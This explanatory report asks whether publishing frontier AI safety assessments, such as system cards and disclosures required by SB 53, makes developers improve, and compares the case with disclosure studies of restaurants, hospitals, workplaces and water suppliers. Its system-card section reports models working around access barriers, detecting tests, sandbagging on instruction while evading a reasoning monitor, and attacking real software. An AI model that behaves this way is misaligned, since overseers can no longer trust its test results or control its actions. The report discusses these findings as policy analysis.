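# Would publishing frontier AI safety assessments make AI developers improve?

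## What is published about the safety of frontier AI models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind usually tests it for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The developer also tests whether the model deceives users or works around restrictions, and checks the safeguards against misuse. Any such test or review is a safety assessment, whoever carries it out.

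Developers publish many of the results of their safety assessments. One argument for publication is that a company that has to show its results will work to improve them. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what companies publish, when they publish it and what the law requires.

The two most important kinds of document are safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, with levels that include High and Critical; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card, which some developers call a "model card" or "model report", is released with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. It also records where the developer thinks the model falls among the levels the framework set in advance. Free Systems'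 *Model Cards*, an online index, lists 28 such cards from nine developers.

### Inside one system card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. The card opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, most of them good news. The two exceptions are that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

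The card then covers ordinary product safety, with results on conversations about self-harm and violence, users under 18, health questions and factual errors. It also reports results on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's training, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. A long section on alignment covers whether the model stays within what its developer and users intend. In one test, the model runs into a barrier partway through an office task, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

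The Preparedness Framework governs the last part of the main text, on biology, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. Pre-mitigation results indicate what a model could do without some or all of its safeguards, while post-mitigation results indicate what still gets through with the safeguards on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra both ways. With OpenAI's filters off, Astra scored 57.8% on a test of virology knowledge, the highest score SecureBio had seen. With safeguards on, it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed slightly fewer harmless ones (95.3% against 99%).

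Even a simple score can depend on a judgment call. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal does not show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI reports both a raw score and an adjusted score that counts refusals as successes. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, the raw score was 63.33% and the adjusted score was 90%, compared with an expert mark of 80%. Of the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High level in biology, Astra beats the mark on two by raw score and on three by adjusted score. Counting refusals as successes is the more cautious choice, and OpenAI discloses it. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the card does not distinguish this choice, a preference for one kind of error over another, from a technical one, and that nobody can compel OpenAI to do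 so.

### Who produces the findings

Most findings come from the developer itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran the majority of the tests in-house. For such tests the company chooses what to measure, pays for the work, interprets the outcome and decides what to print. The interpretation can be loose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next model in the series, complains that Anthropic gathers a mass of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. On biology, Mowshowitz wants to know what higher number would have triggered the next level. (Mowshowitz also thinks that most of the decisions turn out well.)

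Government institutes are a second source. The publicly funded UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests, but it needs the developer's permission to do so before release. It ran four evaluations of Astra that are relevant to monitoring. One measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, expressed roughly as the time a person would need. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it noted that limited time had kept its analysis shallow. OpenAI published these caveats with the findings. Developers do not always give the institute access before release. Anthropic gave it none for Mythos 5.1, as Martino Lena notes, though the card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on the institute's testing. The institute can also publish under its own name, so the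 developer does not fully control what is published.

Third-party evaluators, such as SecureBio and the security company Irregular, are organizations outside both the developer and the government. Irregular gave Astra 226 problems in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The evaluator often designs the test, but the developer chooses the evaluator, decides how much access to give it, and sometimes sets the criteria for judging the results. For example, four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The developer may pay the evaluator a fee, or the evaluator may be a nonprofit funded by donors, and readers have reason to check which.

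An evaluator's findings usually reach the public as a few paragraphs in the developer's card. Some evaluators also publish separately, which can give critics grounds to dispute the developer's account. In November 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, published an estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Days later, Mowshowitz used the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

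### From test to replacement

OpenAI describes most of the steps that led to Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. Well before the launch, difficult problems in a hacking test led to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded with strict controls on training and testing. Soon afterward it judged that Astra might reach the Critical level. It encrypted the model's files, monitored its work for signs of misbehavior and paused internal jobs that did not meet the new rules. The company was thus using Astra internally, under restrictions, before it published the model's card.

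OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and watched without offering hints. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack from them. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked for an attack on the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also compromised an operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. After weighing all these results, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical definition.

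OpenAI staff then wrote an internal Safeguards Report, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and the leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The card summarizes that report, without details that could help attackers. Anyone who read the summary on September 3 saw the reasons for a decision OpenAI had already made. Anthropic also informs the public after it has decided. Outside testers contribute to its launch decisions, but the public sees their findings in a card published with the launch.

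Some information comes out earlier. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and in its August 2026 report it explained why it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's September 1 card repeats that rating for the new model, Mythos 5.1. Readers of the August report could therefore have known the general assessment before the card came out, but not the results for that model.

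Developers can revise a card after publishing it. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's alignment results that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. On September 22, it corrected Astra's health scores, which a faulty test setup had distorted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9, and Anthropic corrected it two days later, mostly fixing labels and descriptions.

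Developers soon replace each model with a newer one. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks later. The Free Systems index lists seven OpenAI models between November 2025 and September 2026. An outsider who needs three months to check a published result will often be writing about a model that its developer has already replaced. The tests change too. OpenAI retired several for Astra, some because models had come close to the maximum score, and it warns readers against comparing scores in older cards directly with the new ones.

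### What the law requires

Until 2026, American developers published this safety information voluntarily. On January 1, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, began requiring developers to publish safety information. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. All four require developers to disclose some information to the public and other information to an authority.

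| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What goes to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Critical safety incidents; regular summaries of risks from internal use of models |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety framework and risk assessments, much as in California | Critical safety incidents |
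| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Safety framework and risk assessments, much as in California | Critical safety incidents |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Enforceable by the EU's AI Office since August 2, 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Full framework and model report; serious incidents; other documents on request |

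SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, and it puts the fullest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, so a release-day card meets this requirement and the public has no right to see the results sooner. The developer may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, as the policy group Center Forward (2026) notes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and one complaint already accuses OpenAI of breaking the law.

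SB 53 sets no safety threshold that a model must meet, so a developer can publish an alarming result and still legally release the model if its own framework allows it. This follows from the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have a role in checking. On this account, disclosure is partly a way to prepare later policy, and it could do that even if no developer changed anything in response.

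New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to align it with California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. One is that New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Another is a dedicated oversight office, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* identifies as New York's main addition. According to KPMG, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not bind anyone yet.

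Illinois went further than either by requiring large developers to have outside auditors check each year whether they have complied with their own frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as otherwise a close copy of the other two. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had a heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the emerging state model as the basis of a de facto national standard.

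The European rules put more emphasis on disclosure to the regulator. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not itself require them to publish their safety results. A qualified duty to publish comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, so it has more power than any reader to check the claims in a system card. Martino Lena nevertheless doubts that this access is enough, because the Code specifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant, so a developer can comply while revealing little.

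### Three meanings of improvement

People who argue that publication makes developers improve may mean any of three things by "improve". The first is better reporting, which is fuller, earlier or more accurate. For example, OpenAI improved its reporting when it corrected Astra's health scores, but the correction did not change the model.

Some published results show a model, or a model with its safeguards, doing better on safety tests. On OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, Astra's success rate at resisting attacks was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan, an outside firm, tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts. That estimate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Both tests show improvement, but OpenAI's 99.79% makes the problem sound closer to solved than Gray Swan's 8.5% does.

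Most people ultimately care whether AI systems are safer, meaning less likely to cause serious harm in actual use, counting the model, its safeguards and the developer's own security. Better test scores are imperfect evidence of this, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work, it found signs of test awareness in 8.83% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would earn better scores without being safer. This probably doesn't fully explain the recent gains in scores, because GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, still received about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI excluded tasks in which any of the three models had expressed such a suspicion.

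Reporting can also improve while safety gets worse. For example, OpenAI published the results of an experiment in which it told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, down from nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even when safety does improve, publication may not be the cause. The September card for Astra describes much tighter internal controls than the July card for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes them to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's own hacking ability.

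## How has publishing results improved performance in other fields?

In the United States, restaurants, factories, hospitals and water suppliers have had to publish safety results for decades. There are thousands of these organizations, and new rules often apply to some before others or treat large ones differently from small ones. Researchers can therefore compare organizations that had to publish with similar ones that did not. There are too few frontier AI developers for such a comparison. The studies found that some groups of organizations improved a good deal after disclosure and others hardly reacted, and the best-known success is weaker than it first appeared.

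### The action cycle

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil directed a research project at Harvard on laws that make organizations publish facts about themselves. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, reviewed eight such laws and explained their results with a model called the action cycle. It has six steps:

1. A law or policy requires an organization to disclose something.
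2. New information becomes public.
3. The people who could use the information notice it and take it into account.
4. They act differently as a result.
5. The organization notices what they did and works out why.
6. The organization responds.

For example, a car buyer sees in the government's rollover ratings that one model tips over more easily than another, and buys the more stable one. The other model's manufacturer then has to notice the lost sales, connect them with the rating rather than with price or styling, and redesign the car. A new design takes three or four years, so even a manufacturer that understands the problem is slow to respond. AI developers release a new model every few months, so they could respond much faster.

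The cycle can break at any step. Fung and colleagues think it usually breaks because the information never becomes part of how people make decisions. For that to happen, the information must reach people when and where they decide, in a form they can use, and must bear on something they want and have a real choice about. American employers, for instance, have to give workers data sheets on the hazardous chemicals they handle. But workers see the sheets only after they have taken the job, and in several studies they understood about 60% of the contents.

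The organization needs embedded information too. Its managers will respond if the public's reaction affects something they care about, such as profit or reputation, if it reaches them through channels they already watch, and if they can make sense of it. Fung and colleagues regard embedding on both sides as the most important condition for success, assuming that the information is accurate. (That is a large assumption for a system card.)

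Companies sometimes act before the public reacts. A 1986 law required American manufacturers to report how much toxic pollution they released, and some promised drastic cuts almost a year before the first figures came out. Companies can act on the reaction they expect, so publication may have influenced them even when no public reaction is visible.

### Having effects and being effective

If a law only requires a factory to publish its emissions, the managers have to guess whether anyone will object, to what, and how much the objections will cost. They would know how much the factory may emit if there were a limit, or what each ton would cost if there were a tax. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that governments increasingly turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish but sets no safety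 threshold, so they have to make similar guesses.

Managers and the public can both misjudge published results. The 1986 law made factories report how many pounds of each chemical they released. Journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters", which gave managers a reason to cut total pounds, whether or not they cut the most harmful chemicals. Reported releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999. Part of the drop came from changes in how companies estimated their releases, and some companies may have switched to more toxic chemicals that they did not have to report.

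Fung and colleagues say a disclosure law has effects if it changes what people or organizations do, but is effective only if those changes significantly advance the law's purpose. Congress introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. If shoppers use the labels to find cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have had an effect but failed to serve that purpose. Publishing AI safety assessments would fail in the same way if developers improved their test scores without making their systems safer.

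### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Fung and colleagues rated three of the eight laws highly effective. One of these, Los Angeles County's restaurant grading system, became the standard example of successful disclosure.

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, an A, B or C, in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but now people could see the results when deciding where to eat.

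*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) measured the effects of the grades using every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of about 13,500 restaurants from sales tax records, and hospital admissions throughout California. Before the grades, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterward, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. The grades also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Customers reacted to the information and restaurants apparently reacted to the customers, as the action cycle predicts.

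But inspectors might simply have become more generous, knowing that a bad grade would now cost the owner money. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at an outcome that inspectors do not control, hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that usually come from food. In 1998 these fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Digestive illnesses unrelated to food showed no such gap. Jin and Leslie concluded that the grades had cut food-related admissions by about 20%.

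The figure for the drop in illness was influential. *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of Fung, Graham and Weil's 2007 book, used Los Angeles as its leading example, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the drop in 61% of the local debates it identified.

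Ho and colleagues had been planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They calculated that even a 20% drop in admissions would be hard to detect there, and wanted to know why it had been so clear in Los Angeles. They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. The longer record shows a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the mid-1990s, mainly from eggs, which was dying down just as the grades came in. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak and did not grade its restaurants:

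| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then repeated Jin and Leslie's analysis on the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, yet the analysis showed a drop there about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

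In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) pointed out that the decline in Los Angeles still stands out against central and northern California, though they accepted that it does not against the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have had benefits in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but those benefits would have to be about as large as the ones in Los Angeles, and salmonella was falling in both counties before 1998. The outbreak is a simpler explanation. The grades may still have improved health. Food poisoning puts few people in the hospital, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that improved research designs could miss even a substantial effect.

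The findings on revenue and inspection scores still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But without the hospital figures, there is little evidence that scores rose because kitchens were cleaner rather than because inspectors were more lenient. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start of the program to 83% by 2003, and either explanation would fit. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), which studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable. Leslie had warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that health insurers with a public report card might chase the best grade even if the criteria were poor.

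Later evidence supports the idea that information works better when it is embedded. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the restaurant review site Yelp, measured the effect of showing hygiene scores beside reviews. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to receive another.

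### Public reporting of medical errors

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others, which gave patients good reason to compare them. Congress did not adopt the national reporting system the institute recommended, but New York, Pennsylvania and other states had introduced public report cards on hospitals and doctors during the 1990s. Fung and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 2004 and judged these systems ineffective.

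The first problem was getting reliable information about hospitals' performance. It can take a long investigation to tell a medical error from a bad outcome that nobody could have prevented. Few people are present when an error happens, and hospitals that feared lawsuits had strong reasons to keep quiet. Some doctors also objected that the report cards focused on death rates and did not adequately adjust for how sick the patients were.

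Patients then made little use of the report cards. Few knew about them, few doctors discussed them, and most people still relied on advice from their doctor, family and friends. Even a well-informed patient might have had no real choice, because many hospital stays are emergencies, and distance and insurance limit where people can go. One study found that patients did not abandon hospitals with high death rates. Another found that well-rated hospitals and doctors gained some market share, but only in certain areas.

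The last part of the cycle was weak as well. Hospital managers were not used to tracking what patients thought about safety, and many hospitals were short of money. Some of the responses that did occur may have made matters worse. Research on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania associated the report cards with more operations on healthier patients, which lowers a surgeon's death rate without any improvement in the surgery. (It also found more of the sickest patients going to better hospitals.)

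Frontier AI shares some of these difficulties. The worst harms are rare, experts dispute the measures, and the organization that knows most about a failure also has the strongest reason not to report it. But unlike a patient in an ambulance, a company choosing an AI model has time to compare several suppliers.

### Organizations that changed without losing customers

Few members of the public will choose an AI model by reading its system card. The most likely readers are experts, and there are only a few suppliers to choose from. The most useful precedents are therefore cases where ordinary consumers had little influence.

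One example comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year. In 2009 OSHA adopted a policy of issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The releases described the violations in detail and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

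In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) isolated the effect of publicity using the penalty cutoff for OSHA press releases. Plants with penalties just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, but only those above it get a press release. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance. The American Economic Association's research summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports a 73% fall in violations. By comparison, an inspection typically reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%.

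In a 2017 draft of the study, Johnson considers several reasons why employers might respond to bad publicity about a neighboring factory, including fear of the regulator, and finds the best evidence for fear of their workers. Workplaces improved substantially where unions were strong in the surrounding area, whether or not they had a union themselves, but did not improve where unions were weak. Johnson infers that employers acted to avoid costly demands from their staff. Workers can also go to the regulator. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry after a press release. The extra tips led to more inspections and fewer injuries.

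Because of the cutoff, this is the strongest evidence here that publicity can change organizations without any action by their customers. But the publicity concerned violations that were defined by law, found by government inspectors, and already penalized. System cards usually involve no legal standard, government inspection, or penalty.

Drinking water is an even clearer case of customers without a choice, since nearly all American water suppliers are local monopolies. Since the late 1990s, they have had to produce an annual report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to their customers. Smaller ones can publish it in a newspaper, and the smallest need only provide it on request. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The large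 suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years. Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%, according to Bennear and Olmstead's summary of the results in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*.

*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the work to the whole country. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least the first four years. Most of the reduction came from the requirement to publish at all. Mailing the report or posting it online had little additional effect that was consistent across the models. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of embedded information, under which a report delivered to every mailbox should have more influence than one in a local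 newspaper.

If customers could not switch and the method of delivery hardly mattered, something else must have made suppliers improve. After the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead favored political pressure as the explanation, whether customers complained or suppliers only expected them to. They doubted that suppliers were learning from their own reports, because suppliers already had to send the same violations to the state. They changed their minds after seeing the national data, because the improvement did not vary with customers' income, race or politics, as it probably would have under political pressure. Baker and colleagues now consider this internal learning the most likely cause, though they have no data on what any supplier changed, and the earlier objection still partly applies. They also could not rule out that suppliers had sampled their water in ways that avoided detecting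 violations, as earlier research had found.

Environmental ratings written for investors who want to avoid polluters have a smaller and more expert audience. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied such ratings using a natural experiment created when a major rating agency expanded its coverage. An earlier draft, *Shamed and Able*, covers more than 650 firms. Companies with poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, and those that could improve cheaply improved the most. The evidence is weaker than Johnson's because heavy polluters also have more left to cut, which may explain part of the difference. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, who found that rated companies cut emissions further when their peers were also rated. This finding is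 relevant to an industry with a few close rivals.

Ratings can also backfire. In the early 1990s, KLD Research & Analytics began identifying companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the others did not react, while the companies KLD had praised cut their giving by about 25%. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers did not want shareholders to think they were giving away too much money. An AI developer could similarly be tempted to do less on safety if its customers took a strong safety rating to mean that its model refuses too many requests.

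Mortgage lending shows that publishing results can have more effect when regulators take them into account. American banks have had to disclose their lending patterns since 1975. Borrowers rarely look at the figures, but community groups have used them to build public cases against particular banks. These groups might have achieved little if regulators didn't also consider the figures when a bank asks for permission to merge with another. Fung and colleagues cite research showing that banks tended to improve their lending before applying to merge.

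### Conditions for frontier AI

A developer might learn something useful just by compiling its results, as the water suppliers perhaps did, and no outside reader would have to do anything. Otherwise, publishing safety assessments can be expected to make frontier AI safer only if the following conditions hold:

1. Bad results come out. OSHA's inspectors went looking for violations, but a developer that chooses its own tests may avoid one it expects to fail.
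2. The results measure something that matters for safety, and readers can compare them between developers and over time. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research, treat this comparability as one of the things that distinguish disclosure from advertising or a brand name.
3. The results reach people with a decision to make, before they make it, in a form that they or their advisers can use.
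4. Those people want safer AI and have some power to get it, such as another supplier to turn to, a permit to refuse or a credible threat to quit.
5. The developer notices their reaction or expects it, and would lose more by ignoring it than by fixing the problem.
6. Making the system safer is easier for the developer than getting a better result by changing the test, the sample or the report.

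## Do customers, insurers and investors reward better safety results?

Customers can switch developers, insurers can charge less or refuse cover, and investors can put their money elsewhere. Any of them could make a good safety result profitable. But first they have to see the result, compare it with a rival's and have a real alternative. They also need a reason to care, which depends a good deal on who would be harmed.

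### Harms to buyers and harms to outsiders

Some failures described in a system card would hurt the customer. An AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page may leak the customer's files, and an unreliable one may spoil the customer's work. Other failures would mostly hurt people who aren't customers, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

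Buyers have a private reason to pay for protection against leaks and errors, but very little private reason to pay for protection against weapons. Suppose that a safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. It also refuses some harmless requests, which costs each of the developer's one million customers $100 a year. The safeguard is well worth having, since it prevents $1 billion of damage at a cost of $100 million. But each customer pays $100 for about 12 cents' worth of protection. A customer who thinks only of that bargain will prefer a rival without the safeguard. (The numbers are invented, but the problem is a standard one in economics, where such damage to third parties is called an externality.)

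OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra cover both kinds of protection. Resistance to hidden instructions protects the customer, while refusing dangerous biology requests protects everyone. But the model also refuses some harmless biology questions, which makes it less useful to the biologists who ask them and not to other people.

Thieves can use a model that is good at hacking to attack a bank, but the bank does not protect itself by choosing a safer supplier, because the thieves can use a model it never bought. Buyers might care more about harm to outsiders if courts held them liable for it, or if they minded being involved in it, as some people do when they buy coffee or clothes.

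### Individual users

Users have alternatives. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Google's Gemini for 25%, but four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different ones for different tasks. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed more enthusiastic users, recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and found that 82% used at least two. ChatGPT's share has also fallen, from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in a Gizmodo article (Pearl, 2026).

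Users are much less likely to see the safety findings. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant trains on their conversations, even though this affects them directly and is easier to look up than a result in a 200-page system card. Those who did know took more steps to protect themselves, such as deleting their history. Knowing predicted these steps better than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale did, so information might change what users do if it reached them.

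Users seem to judge an assistant largely by using it. Among people who had used Claude, 76% ranked it among the three they trusted most, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Zou points out that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. Users can learn from experience that an assistant makes things up, but not whether it would help someone else build a weapon.

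Zou also ran an experiment in which each respondent chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans that differed in price and three other features. On average, respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. All three features benefit the user. The plans did not include a safety test result, and neither did the nine reasons for choosing an assistant that Awan and colleagues asked about. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a larger experiment with about 5,000 Americans, but the features they name are the type of provider, performance, access and price. None of these studies can show whether users would pay for a safer model.

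There is better evidence that people will pay for a label that protects their own data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 participants a personalized shopping assistant that saved them money but might leak their data to a seller, who would then offer them a worse deal. Participants later bid their own earnings for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak in a second round, and on average they bid more than the label was worth in theory. The risk of a leak discouraged participants from using the assistant when they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, but not when they knew it was exactly 30%. A developer might therefore gain customers by publishing an exact figure, even a mediocre one.

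Real labels are less reliable than the one in the experiment, and people respond to them less consistently. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier research in which seals on shopping websites raised trust, and a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

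A good safety result may not win over many people who avoid chatbots, either. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 83% of non-users cited lack of interest as a reason and 79% cited concern about their personal information. In a British and American survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 51.4% of non-users said they would stay away even with a strong security guarantee.

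Users did react to a dispute about the safe use of AI in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* (Andrews, 2026), Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and by March its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. People who switched cited political and ethical concerns, so at least some of them cared about more than their own data. But they were reacting to a news story about what two companies would agree to do, which is much easier to follow than a test result. The effect was also limited. In June only 7% of Zou's respondents used Claude as their main assistant, and ChatGPT reached 1 billion monthly active users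 even as public feeling about AI was getting worse, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

### Business buyers

A company that buys AI for thousands of employees has more at stake than an individual subscriber, and it may have staff who can understand a system card. It usually has alternatives too. Andrews notes that many organizations use several models.

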